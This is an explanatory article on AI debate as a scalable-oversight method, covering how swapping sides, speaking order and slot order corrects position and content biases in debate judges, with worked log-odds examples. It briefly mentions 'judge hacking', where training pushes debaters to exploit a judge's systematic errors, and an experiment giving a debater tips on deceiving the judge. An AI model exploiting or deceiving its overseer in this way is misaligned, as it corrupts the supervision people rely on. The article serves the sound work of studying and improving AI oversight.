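# Swapping Sides and Randomizing Order to Correct Biased Debate Judges

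## What a debate judge can get wrong, and what can be exchanged

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot easily check. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

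Some of a debate judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the arguments. A judge may favor the answer listed first or the debater who spoke last. Researchers try to correct for this by showing the judge the same debate again with the answers swapped, rerunning the debate with the debaters' sides switched, or randomizing the order. How much these methods help depends on the source of the bias.

### A question, two answers and a judge who knows less

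Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have thought of neither point but can weigh each one once it is raised, and the agents have a reason to raise them because one wins only if the other loses. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues regard as open to test.

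In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. In most later experiments, the experimenter instead takes a question with a known correct answer, adds a wrong but plausible one, and assigns one answer to each debater. The debaters write for a fixed number of rounds, often three. The judge then reads the transcript of what they wrote and chooses an answer.

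We learn little about oversight from a debate experiment unless the judge is at a disadvantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters argued over questions about a science-fiction story they had been given, while the judge saw only their arguments and any passages they quoted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) withheld no text and relied on a gap in ability instead. The debater model outperforms the judge models on standard benchmarks, and the human judges had no expertise in the subject.

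Debaters can take turns simultaneously or sequentially, as defined in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). With simultaneous turns, both debaters write their arguments for a round having seen only the earlier rounds. With sequential turns, one debater writes first and the other sees that argument before replying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) combined the two. Its debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously, and then debater A spoke before debater B in every round.

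In sequential debates, the second speaker gets an extra opportunity to attack and a last word that nobody can refute, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Simultaneous turns remove this imbalance, but one debater's arguments still come first in the transcript the judge reads. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the arguments of the debater named Alice always appear before those of the debater named Bob.

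Whoever asked the question can act on the answer that the judge's verdict favors. In the original proposal, though, verdicts are mainly used for training. Irving and colleagues note that a finished system need not hold debates at all. It can stop after stating its answer, because the judged debates have already trained it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise evaluates debate mainly as a way for a weaker judge to assign rewards to a stronger model's answers in training.

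The reward can be each player's share of the judge's votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player solves a mathematics problem, another criticises the solution, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solver should win. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, before any penalties for length or format.

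A judge's wrong verdict misleads a person once if they take it as an answer, but if the verdict is used as a training reward, it makes the winning behaviour a little more likely in the next debate. If the judge keeps erring in one direction, training can push the debaters in that direction too. Researchers call the exploitation of a judge's errors judge hacking.

### Slot bias and content bias

A slot is the position in which a judge sees an answer and its arguments (first or second, A or B). Slot bias is a judge's tendency to favour whatever is in a particular slot. For example, someone who tastes two coffees may favour the first cup, whichever coffee is in it, so swapping the order would also switch which coffee they favour.

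Content bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer or argument because of a feature that stays with it wherever it appears but is not evidence of correctness. For example, a car owner hears two mechanics explain the same noise and believes the one who uses more technical words. The speaking order makes no difference, because the same mechanic uses more jargon either way.

Khan and colleagues list two biases of their model judges that differ in this way: positional bias, which depends on the slot an answer occupies, and verbosity bias (a preference for longer arguments, even worse ones), which follows the argument when the sides swap. Features other than style, such as length and jargon, can also follow an argument. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the human habit of rating an argument by prior beliefs instead of by its logic. An answer that already sounds right to the judge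 sounds just as right in the second slot. Rhetoric may have the same effect, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies that the experimenters introduce on purpose give one side an advantage.

Content bias is harder to distinguish from good judgment than the definition suggests. An argument may be long because it contains more evidence, and a judge who favours it is then partly right. Only the part of the preference that the evidence doesn't justify is bias, and nobody can determine that part from a single verdict.

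The second speaker's advantage under sequential turns can have two sources. One is slot bias, where the judge prefers whatever comes last. The other is that the second speaker has read the first speaker's argument before writing, so the second argument may be better aimed, and a fair judge would notice. The judge isn't at fault for that part of the advantage, but it is still no evidence about which answer is correct.

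### Three things that can change places

Suppose two debaters argue about why the captain in a story turns the ship round. Answer a1 is that the engine is failing, and answer a2 is that new orders have arrived. Debater D1 defends a1, and debater D2 defends a2. The judge sees a1 and D1's arguments in the first slot and picks a1. We can't tell from this one verdict whether the judge picked a1 because the story supports it, because the judge leans towards the first slot, because D1 spoke at a better moment, or because D1 is the better advocate.

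A presentation swap changes only the slots, so the debaters write nothing new. The researcher takes the finished transcript, puts a2 and D2's arguments first and a1 and D1's arguments second, and asks the judge again. This works with simultaneous turns. With sequential turns, D2's argument replies to D1's argument from the same round, so the judge would read the reply first. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues therefore swapped the arguments only in simultaneous debates and alternated the opening speaker in sequential ones.

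That alternation is a speaking-order swap, in which the debaters hold the debate again with the other answer's advocate speaking first. D1 still defends a1. The text changes because each debater now responds to different material, so the researcher compares two debates instead of the two readings of one debate that a presentation swap gives. The slots normally change too, because the first speaker's words normally appear first. Irving and colleagues suggested a version in 2018 in which each agent goes first in one debate and second in another, and the human judges which agent did better overall.

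In a role swap, the debaters repeat the debate, each arguing for the answer the other defended before. D1 now argues that orders have arrived, and D2 that the engine is failing. Khan and colleagues swap roles because some answers are easier to defend than others, which gives an unfair advantage to whoever gets the easier one. A role swap leaves open an important choice about the slots. Either a1 keeps the first slot and D2 moves into it, or D1 keeps the first slot and argues for a2 from there.

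"Swap" can refer to different exchanges. To judge in both orders, Khan and colleagues showed the same debates again in a new arrangement, while Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 experiments, generated new debates for the reverse order.

The idea is much older than AI debate. Psychologists have long used counterbalancing when they give people two tasks. Half the people start with one task and half with the other, so that practice and fatigue don't always affect the same task.

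### Which answer is right, and which debater persuades

Researchers use debates to settle two questions that are easily confused. One is which answer is right. Khan and colleagues measure success on this question by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. They have two copies of the same model argue so that neither side has a stronger debater.

The other question is which debater is more persuasive. To measure this, Khan and colleagues compute a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of answers to debaters. The win rate can be computed without a known correct answer, so it is still usable for the moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, where judge accuracy has no meaning.

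An exchange can correct one of these measurements and leave the other as crooked as before. Take the worst possible judge, one who always picks the first slot without reading anything. In the original debate this judge picks a1, and so D1 wins. Adding the verdict after one exchange gives these totals:

| Exchange | Verdicts for the answers | Verdicts for the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation swap | a1: 1, a2: 1 | D1: 1, D2: 1 |
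| Role swap, a1 stays in the first slot | a1: 2, a2: 0 | D1: 1, D2: 1 |
| Role swap, D1 stays in the first slot | a1: 1, a2: 1 | D1: 2, D2: 0 |

If the debaters swap roles but a1 stays in the first slot, a judge who always picks that slot gives each debater one win, which is the right result for a judge who can't tell them apart. But a1 wins both debates because of its position, so the results don't show which answer is better. If a1 happens to be correct, the judge even scores perfect accuracy. If D1 stays in the first slot instead, each answer wins once, but D1 wins both debates and wrongly appears to be the stronger debater.

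The presentation swap comes out level in both columns, but D1 defends a1 in both readings. If an attentive judge replaces the lazy one and picks a1 both times, the researcher still doesn't know whether a1 won on its merits or because D1 was the more skilled debater. The swap doesn't correct content bias either. If D1's arguments are full of jargon, the jargon changes slots along with a1 and biases the judge towards a1 each time.

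### Log-odds, expected value and variance

Real judges are biased to different degrees, though we have so far treated them as either biased or unbiased. A few terms from statistics help describe how biased a judge is.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A judge with a 75% chance of picking the correct answer has odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75%, about 2.2 at 90%, and negative below 50%. A researcher can model separate influences on the judge, such as the merit of the arguments and the slot, as amounts that add up on this scale. An influence of 1.1 takes a judge from 50% to 75%, but a second influence of the same size takes the judge only from 75% to 90%. On this model, a slot bias of fixed strength shifts the percentages more in a close debate than in a lopsided one.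 The model assumes that influences on real judges add up this way, which is a common kind of assumption. The Elo ratings that Khan and colleagues compute for debaters, using a system from chess, rely on the same kind of curve, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of 10 to 1.

The expected value of a quantity is its average over many repetitions. If a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a judge who is right 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.7. Variance measures how widely results scatter around the expected value. It is their average squared distance from that value, which is 0.21 for this judge.

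Collecting more independent debates of the same kind averages out scatter but not bias, which is an error in the expected value. This difference matters when choosing between the two common ways of handling slots, a single random order and both-orders judging. With a single random order, the slots are assigned at random and each debate is judged once. The correct answer then gets the favoured slot about half the time, and under certain conditions the slot's effect on the average disappears, although one side still has the favoured slot in each debate. With both-orders judging, each debate is judged once in each slot order and the two verdicts are combined. This can also reduce the scatter, but it requires a second judgment for every debate.

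## How to carry out each exchange

A presentation swap works only if nothing in the arguments refers to the slot they first appeared in. The researcher therefore has to plan for the swap in the instructions given to the debaters before the debate starts.

### Rearranging a finished transcript

Khan and colleagues wrote their instructions to allow for the swap. Each debater reads the question, the answer it must defend (marked "your answer") and the other answer (marked "opponent answer"). The labels A and B and the opponent's name do not appear in the instructions. From the second round on, the debater also reads the transcript so far, always with its own arguments first, whichever slot the judge will see them in. The debater can't tell which slot it will occupy, so it is unlikely to mention its slot.

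The researcher stores each argument by its answer and round, and adds the letters only when assembling a transcript for the judge. In the debate about the captain, one version lists the failing engine as answer A and the new orders as answer B, and the argument for the engine comes first in every round, under the heading Debater A. The other version swaps the answers, so the argument for the new orders comes first in every round under that heading. Both versions keep the rounds in sequence, because Khan and colleagues tell their debaters to criticise the opponent in round two and reply to the opponent's criticisms in round three. Printing all of one side's arguments before the other's would put some replies ahead of the criticisms they address.

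The letters thus stay with the slots when the debaters swap. The judge's instructions state that Debater A argues for answer A, and Debater A always comes first, so the same instructions fit both versions. The judge model and its settings must stay the same too. Khan and colleagues set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. At a higher temperature, a judge might change its verdict on a second reading of the same version, and the researcher could mistake that change for an effect of the slots. Each version should also go to the judge in a fresh conversation, because a judge that can see its first verdict may repeat it.

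The judge replies with a letter that stands for a different answer in each version, so the researcher has to translate letters into answers before counting anything. A judge who replies A and then B has picked the same answer twice, while one who replies A both times has changed answers, which is a flip.

The swap also changes two things at once, because the answer that gets the letter A also moves to the top. It balances out a bias toward the letter or the top position, but it can't show which bias the judge had. Telling them apart would require additional versions in which Debater B comes first.

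### Words that tie an argument to its slot

A rearranged transcript misleads the judge if it contains words that were true only in the original arrangement, such as the letters, names and gendered pronouns that Khan and colleagues mention. Suppose D2, writing as Debater B, complains that "Debater A misquotes the first mate". After the swap, D2 is Debater A, so D2 appears to be complaining about their own quotation. If the debaters are called Alice and Bob, the researcher also has to find every "his" and "her" that refers to a debater, and leave alone those that refer to people in the story.

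Phrases about position or time cause the same problem, and a search for names won't find them. Examples are "as I said first", "the argument above" and "my opponent, who has yet to reply".

Search and replace is a poor remedy, partly because "A" is also an English word. It is safer to discard the argument and have the debater write another. Khan and colleagues already do this for other faults. They generate spare drafts and reject those shorter than 70 or longer than 150 words. In some experiments, a debater revises its argument after reading another model's critique, and they reject any revision containing the word "critique". A researcher can add slot words to the same filter, and should apply it to both debaters. The check is worthwhile even with careful instructions. Khan and colleagues' instructions still give each debater its own name, which it might use to sign an argument.

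Slots can also affect a debate before the judge reads it. In many of these experiments, each debater writes up to 32 drafts of an argument, and another model selects the most persuasive. The selecting model reads each draft in slot A or B opposite a stock reply, and the draft's score is the probability the model gives to that letter. All of one debater's drafts sit in the same slot, so a steady lean towards that slot raises every score without changing the ranking. A very strong lean could hide the differences between drafts, and rearranging the transcript afterwards can't undo a bad choice. Khan and colleagues found an extreme lean in GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It always predicted A when they tried it as a source of confidence scores for verdicts.

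### When the second speaker has already replied

Sequential debates can't be rearranged, even if nobody mentions a letter. Suppose D1 writes that the engine has been losing pressure since morning, and D2 replies in the same round that the gauge is broken. If the researcher puts D2's argument first, it rebuts a claim nobody has made yet. D1 then brings up the pressure without mentioning the gauge, and looks evasive. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, only the opening statements could be swapped, because the debaters wrote them simultaneously.

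For a sequential debate, the researcher needs to swap the speaking order and rerun the debate from an empty transcript, keeping the instructions, number of rounds and word limit the same. If the debaters have not mentioned the answers' letters, the researcher can swap the letters and the order in which the question lists the answers without a rerun, leaving the speeches where they are. This balances out a judge's bias toward the letter A but not a bias toward the debater who speaks last.

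In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used both formats on the same 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. Every pair of four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated each question, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. In the simultaneous format, each pair debated each question twice, swapping stances the second time, and the judge read each transcript in both slot orders. In the sequential format, each pair also debated each question twice, with the other model opening the second time, but the judge read each transcript only once. The six pairs therefore produced 24 verdicts per question in the simultaneous format and 12 in the sequential one.

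In the sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more often than the first in five of the six pairings, all but GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pairing held 290 debates, so an unbiased judge would give the second speaker about 145 wins, and would give 160 or more only about 4% of the time.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speaking second, because two debates per question are too few to alternate everything. Carro and colleagues write in their main text that two models that chose opposite stances kept them in both debates, but in an appendix they describe each model as arguing both stances and opening at least once. Under the appendix's version, the first debate in the captain example has D1 open for a1 and D2 reply for a2. The debaters then swap answers, and D2 opens the second debate for a1. Each debater has opened once and defended both answers, but a1's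 advocate has opened both times. If the judge prefers a2 for any reason, the second speaker wins both debates.

Some of the second speaker's advantage may come from the answer it defended rather than from the speaking order. The opening model chose its stance after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with its views, and it often chose the stance that would please such a judge, although the real judge had no such persona. This often left the opener arguing against its own beliefs and, where both models held the same view, left the second speaker with the answer they both believed. Debaters in these experiments won more often when they argued for what they believed. On average, the judge picked the same stance in about 86% of the sequential verdicts on a given question, which also suggests that the answer mattered a lot. The comparison with chance treats the 290 debates as independent,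 although they come in pairs on the same 145 questions.

None of this means that the second speaker's advantage isn't real, but its size is uncertain.

Alternating the opener partly protects the comparison between models, since each model opens as often as it replies. GPT-o3 ranked first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both sequential and simultaneous debates. But the bottom two models swapped places. GPT-4o had an Elo rating of about -60 in sequential debates and -35 in simultaneous ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash went from -54 to -88. Some models may be better at replying to an argument they have just read, and alternating the opener doesn't remove that advantage.

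### Choosing simultaneous turns to avoid the problem

In their 2026 study of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns to avoid giving the second speaker an advantage. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers then arranged the arguments in both orders, which they count as 200 debates.

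The same study uses a different method to balance the order within a single transcript. In some experiments, three or seven model judges discuss a debate before giving their final verdicts, and each reads the others' comments one after another. With seven judges, the comments run from judge 1 to judge 7 in the first round of discussion and from judge 7 to judge 1 in the second, so every judge's average place is fourth. For each debate, the researchers also randomly chose which places went to the judges they had instructed to start from a false belief. They used the same random assignment when they compared a panel where most judges started from a correct belief with one where most started from a false belief, so the panels differed only in one judge's starting belief.

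A researcher could alternate which side comes first in each round of a simultaneous debate in the same way, and would need only one verdict. This is weaker than a presentation swap because one side still has the last word in the final round, so the two sides may not have equal influence even if their average position is equal. With three rounds, one side also comes first twice.

### Exchanging the debaters' answers

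A role swap always needs a new debate, because D2 now has to write the case for a1. The question, the two answers, the judge, the number of rounds and the word limit stay the same. In the instructions, only the entries for "your answer" and "opponent answer" are swapped.

A role swap works only if both sides get the same instructions. Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater with the wrong answer its own instructions, including tips on how to deceive. The judge became more accurate, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. If the instructions differ by side, a role swap exchanges them along with the answers, and the researcher can't tell whether the instructions or the answers made the difference. Separate instructions also require the researcher to know the correct answer in advance, which a supervisor of a more capable system won't.

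Khan and colleagues built the role swap into a tournament of 20 debaters, made from four models with various methods of drafting and revising arguments. They paired debaters using the Swiss system from chess, in which each player meets opponents with a similar record. The tournament took 40 matches over four rounds, compared with the 190 needed to play every pair.

Each match has two legs over the same 291 questions. In the first leg, one debater defends the correct answers and its opponent defends the wrong ones. In the second, they exchange answers. A single leg could pick the wrong winner, because the same model is more persuasive with the correct answer than with the wrong one. The debater with more wins over both legs wins the match, and the win rate averaged over the two legs is used to calculate the Elo ratings. A match therefore requires 582 debates, or 1,164 verdicts if each debate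 is judged in both slot orders, as Khan and colleagues do with model judges.

The same judge has to decide both legs. After the tournament, Khan and colleagues had other models judge the transcripts that GPT-4-Turbo had already judged. In one match between a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater and a GPT-4-Turbo debater, GPT-4-Turbo as judge gave the weaker side 18% of the wins, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it 30%. Changing judges between the legs would introduce a difference of this size into the comparison.

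If both debaters are copies of one model with the same settings, swapping their roles only produces another sample of the same debate. The extra sample may still be useful, but it doesn't correct any bias.

### The four-cell design

Two ways of assigning the answers and two slot orders give four combinations, or cells.

| | a1 in the first slot | a2 in the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| D1 defends a1, D2 defends a2 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
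| D2 defends a1, D1 defends a2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |

With simultaneous turns, two debates fill all four cells, because each row uses one transcript in two arrangements. Sequential turns require four debates, and the columns then show both who speaks first and the slot. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous debates to fill the whole table for every pair of models and every question. A model that wins in three of the four cells scores 0.75 on that question.

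The benefit of combining cells depends on whether the researcher wants to find the better answer or the better debater. In the next table, "ease" means how much easier one answer is to defend than the other, and a bias counts as removed if it helps both sides equally often.

| Cells combined | Finding the better answer | Finding the better debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (presentation swap) | Removes slot bias, leaves the debaters' skill | Removes slot bias, leaves ease |
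| 1 and 3 (role swap, a1 stays first) | Removes the debaters' skill, leaves slot bias | Removes slot bias and ease |
| 1 and 4 (role swap, D1 stays first) | Removes slot bias and the debaters' skill | Removes ease, leaves slot bias |
| All four | Removes slot bias and the debaters' skill | Removes slot bias and ease |

Cells 1 and 4 are enough to find the better answer, and cells 1 and 3 to find the better debater.

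Using only two cells makes it hard to explain why verdicts disagree. Suppose a1 wins in cell 1 and a2 wins in cell 4. The winner had the first slot and D1 both times, so either could be the reason. Cell 2 helps to separate them because it is the same transcript as cell 1 with the slots exchanged. If a2 wins there, the slot has changed the verdict, and if a1 wins again, D1's skill is the likelier reason. Over all four cells, each answer and each debater has the first slot twice, so the researcher can estimate slot bias from the number of first-slot wins without any further judging.

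For a match between copies of one model, cells 1 and 2 do the whole job. None of these combinations removes content bias.

### Human judges

The same model can judge a transcript in both slot orders, because it has no memory of the first reading when it starts a fresh conversation. A person would remember the first reading and probably repeat the verdict just to be consistent, so the two orders have to go to different people. For a debate that the judges only read, the researcher prepares both versions and sends one to a randomly chosen half of the judges and the other to the rest.

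When a model judges the same transcript twice, only the slot order changes, but with people the judge changes too, and one judge may be more careful than another. The researcher can therefore learn little about slot bias from a single pair of human verdicts and has to compare averages over many judges.

If each person judges several debates, the researcher can also vary the order within each judge's set. One judge reads the captain debate with a1 first and another debate with a2 first, and the next judge gets the opposite order in each. A careless judge then affects both orders about equally. Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement, a Latin square, to vary which judge saw which question under which type of debate. They also ensured that no judge saw the same story twice, because even a different question about it could reveal useful information. After seven smaller trials, this rule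 left 47 questions for the main test with 21 judges.

They randomized the order of the answers for each transcript instead of showing every judge exactly half the transcripts in each order. They explain the problem with exact balance using a different procedure, consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. A judge who knew that exactly half the advocates were wrong, and who had agreed with the first several, would have a reason to distrust the rest. The same could happen in debates if the correct answer came first exactly half the time for each judge and a judge worked out the rule. Randomizing leaves some judges with an uneven mix, but the mix comes close to even over the whole experiment.

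In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate or one consultancy, so no participant could carry an impression from one debate into the next or compare the two orders. But each person supplied only one case, so the study needed 507 people.

Interactive debates, in which the judge comments or asks questions after each round, have to be run twice, once for each slot order, even though the debaters write simultaneously. A different person has to judge the second debate from the start. People refer to debaters by name or by letter, so Khan and colleagues included both in the debaters' instructions for this format, and the arguments may repeat them. Removing these labels wouldn't be enough to make one debate work for both orders, because the judge's questions depend on what the judge has read so far, possibly including which side came first. The debaters'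 next arguments then answer those questions.

Khan and colleagues report running their human trials in both positions for this reason. They also generated a new transcript for every judge, so the verdicts on a question in the two orders came from different people reading different arguments. Only averages over many debates can therefore show whether position mattered.

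## When averaging over the two orders cancels the bias

Averaging a judge's verdicts over the two slot orders stops slot bias from favouring either answer, but it doesn't make the judge as accurate as one with no slot bias. A simple model of the judge's decision shows why.

Suppose a1, the failing engine, is the correct answer in the captain debate. Let q1 be the probability that the judge picks it when it is in the first slot, and q2 the probability when it is in the second. In a presentation swap, the judge reads the debate once in each order, so the expected accuracy over the two readings is the average, m = (q1 + q2)/2. Half the difference, d = (q1 − q2)/2, measures how much the slot matters, so the judge's accuracy is m + d when the correct answer comes first and m − d when it comes second.

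### Merit and slot as separate pushes

In the model, two things push the judge's log-odds of picking the correct answer up or down. The merit of the arguments contributes θ (theta), which is positive when the correct answer has the better case. The slot contributes β (beta), which is positive when the judge leans towards the first slot. If the correct answer comes first, a positive β helps it. If it comes second, β helps the wrong answer by the same amount, so the sign changes:

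- correct answer first: log-odds = θ + β
- correct answer second: log-odds = θ − β

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to language models that compare pairs of chatbot answers. Statisticians have used this kind of model for paired comparisons since the 1970s.

The average of the two log-odds is exactly θ. The slot term drops out whatever its size, and whichever slot the judge prefers.

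Now suppose the debate is close (θ = 0.5) and the judge has a strong slot bias (β = 1.5). The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), converts log-odds to probabilities.

| | Log-odds | Probability of picking the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer first | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| Correct answer second | −1.0 | 0.269 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| Judge with no slot bias | 0.5 | 0.622 |

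The judge's log-odds, averaged over the two orders, match those of an unbiased judge. The average probability is on the same side of one half as the unbiased judge's, but closer to one half.

A slot bias of 1.5 is large but plausible. Over both orders, the judge in the example picks the first slot about 81% of the time. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of language models compared chatbot answers in both orders and picked the first answer 78% of the time. Some judges prefer the second answer, which *BayesJudge* (2026) reports as a negative position effect. It estimates effects of about −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35 for three models, though its scale may not match β exactly.

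### Why the average stays on the correct side

The proof uses the symmetry of the logistic function, σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). Changing the sign of the log-odds therefore changes the probability from p to 1 − p.

When neither side of a debate has the better case, θ = 0, and the judge picks the correct answer with probability σ(β) if it comes first and σ(−β) if it comes second. These probabilities add up to 1 by symmetry, so their average is one half, however large β is. If the correct answer has the better arguments, θ is above 0. Both probabilities are then higher than at θ = 0, because σ is increasing, so the average is above one half. If θ is below 0, both are lower and the average is below one half. The average is therefore on the same side of one half as an unbiased judge's probability of picking the correct answer.

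The average is also closer to one half, because being second lowers the correct answer's probability more than being first raises it. In the example, the first slot raises the probability from 0.622 to 0.881, or about 26 percentage points, while the second slot lowers it from 0.622 to 0.269, or about 35 points.

The logistic curve is steepest at log-odds of 0 and flattens equally on both sides. When θ is positive, θ − s is closer to 0 than θ + s for every s between 0 and β, so the curve is steeper at θ − s. Moving down from θ by β therefore lowers the probability more than moving up by β raises it. When θ is negative, the upward move changes the probability more.

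Cai and colleagues give a formula for the size of the pull. Let t = tanh(β/2) and u = tanh(θ/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that runs from −1 to 1. Averaging multiplies the unbiased judge's distance from one half by

(1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²).

This factor is about 0.61 in the example. An unbiased judge's verdicts would be 12.2 points above one half, and the averaged verdicts are 7.5 points above it.

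### Averaging log-odds instead of verdicts

Averaging log-odds returns θ exactly, but researchers still average verdicts because a verdict is only a choice and doesn't come with log-odds. To average log-odds for a single debate, a researcher needs the judge's probability in each order. The researcher can get it by asking the judge many times at a temperature above 0 or by reading the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A and B.

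Those letter probabilities can be badly overconfident. Khan and colleagues extracted them from GPT-4-Turbo and found that the model was less confident on average when it changed its answer after a swap. But in many cases, 25% by their count, it was over 98% confident despite reversing its decision.

Log-odds exaggerate small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose a judge gives a1 a probability of 0.98 in one order and a2 0.999 in the other. The plain average for a1 is 0.49, which correctly reflects that the judge is choosing by slot. Averaging the log-odds gives a1 only 0.18, a fairly confident verdict for a2 based entirely on the difference between 98% and 99.9%.

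A judge at temperature 0 gives nearly the same verdict every time it reads the same version of a debate, so q1 and q2 are best understood as its shares of right verdicts over many debates. The researcher can still average them to get m, but the debates differ in merit, so the log-odds of these shares need not average to the θ of any particular debate.

### The accuracy that averaging can't restore

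The loss is easier to see with a different kind of judge. Suppose a judge picks the first slot regardless of the arguments in 30% of debates. In the other 70%, the judge reads carefully and is right 80% of the time in either order. When the correct answer comes first, the judge is right in all of the careless cases and 80% of the careful ones, so q1 = 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86. When it comes second, the judge is wrong in all of the careless cases, so q2 = 0.56. The average is 0.71.

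After averaging over the two orders, neither answer benefits from its position, but the judge is right 71% of the time instead of 80%. In the careless debates, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, which is no better than tossing a coin. The judge never formed an opinion of the arguments in these debates, so a second reading can't recover one.

Averaging the log-odds of 0.86 and 0.56 doesn't recover 0.80 either; it gives about 0.74. The exact result in the previous model depends on the effects of slot and merit adding on the log-odds scale, which they don't do for this judge.

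In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, judges picked the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. Some of these repeated picks may be due to chance rather than habit, so the percentages don't measure exactly how often a judge ignores the answers. If the imaginary judge were careless in 15% of debates, it would average 75.5%.

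In the log-odds model, the loss also depends on how close the debate is. This table keeps β at 1.5.

| Merit of the arguments, θ | Unbiased judge | Average over both orders | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.575 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.797 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 2.2 |

A judge's bias toward one slot lowers accuracy most in moderately lopsided debates, where an unbiased judge would usually be right but the bias is strong enough to change many verdicts. It can't lower accuracy in an even debate, because an unbiased judge would do no better than chance, and in a very lopsided debate the difference between the arguments usually outweighs it.

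Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, describe the same loss as a fall in the judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality. They define D as the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. In close comparisons, averaging over both orders multiplies the sensitivity by about 1 − D². The judge in the running example would pick the first of two equal answers 82% of the time, so D is about 0.64 and the averaged verdicts keep about 60% of the sensitivity. For a judge that picks the first 90% of the time, they keep only 36%.

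They tested the formula on language models judging chatbot answers. They estimated each judge's slot effect on one set of prompts, then measured its sensitivity on other prompts, once adjusting for the slot effect and once without adjusting. For the 15 judges that allowed the comparison, the fall in sensitivity without the adjustment closely matched the formula's prediction. When they averaged verdicts over both orders, Llama-4-Scout kept 54% of its adjusted sensitivity, and gemma-3n-E4B kept 71%. These judges didn't read debates, so the percentages may differ for debate judges, but the arithmetic behind them doesn't depend on what the judge reads.

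Low accuracy after averaging can therefore mean either that the judge can't tell good arguments from bad, or that it can but often chooses by position instead. Awuni and colleagues describe a similar problem when a judge picks a different answer in each order. They score such a pair as a tie, which removes the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had.

The loss can also distort comparisons between judges or between debate formats. Suppose one format produces arguments with θ = 0.5 but leaves the judge with a slot bias of 1.5, while another produces slightly worse arguments, with θ = 0.4, and no slot bias. After averaging, the first format scores 57.5% and the second 59.9%. A researcher could fairly conclude that the judge does better under the second format, but not that its debates contain better arguments. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest slot bias of the model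 judges that Khan and colleagues tested, so this loss may explain part of its lower accuracy after averaging.

### What has to hold for the slot to cancel

Averaging over the two orders removes the slot's influence on which answer wins only if the slot effects are equal and opposite, swapping the answers' slots doesn't change the arguments, and both orders have equal weight.

**Equal and opposite slot effects.** Averaging cancels the bias only if the first slot helps the correct answer as much as it helps the wrong one. The effect can vary in strength between debates, because it cancels within each pair of orders. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured the first slot more strongly when comparing answers for relevance than when comparing them for naturalness. That difference alone would not stop the bias from cancelling.

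The harm comes from a slot whose value depends on the answer in it. The wrong answer might be a simple story that makes a strong first impression, while the correct answer makes sense only after several rounds. Suppose the first slot is worth 0.5 to the correct answer and 1.9 to the wrong one, with θ still at 0.5. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 when the correct answer comes first and 0.5 − 1.9 = −1.4 when it comes second.

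Their average is −0.2 instead of 0.5, because averaging leaves half the difference between the two slot effects, which is −0.7. The judge is right 73.1% of the time in one order and 19.8% in the other, for an average of 46.4%. So even when the two orders are used equally often and the arguments favour the correct answer, the judge picks the wrong one more often than not.

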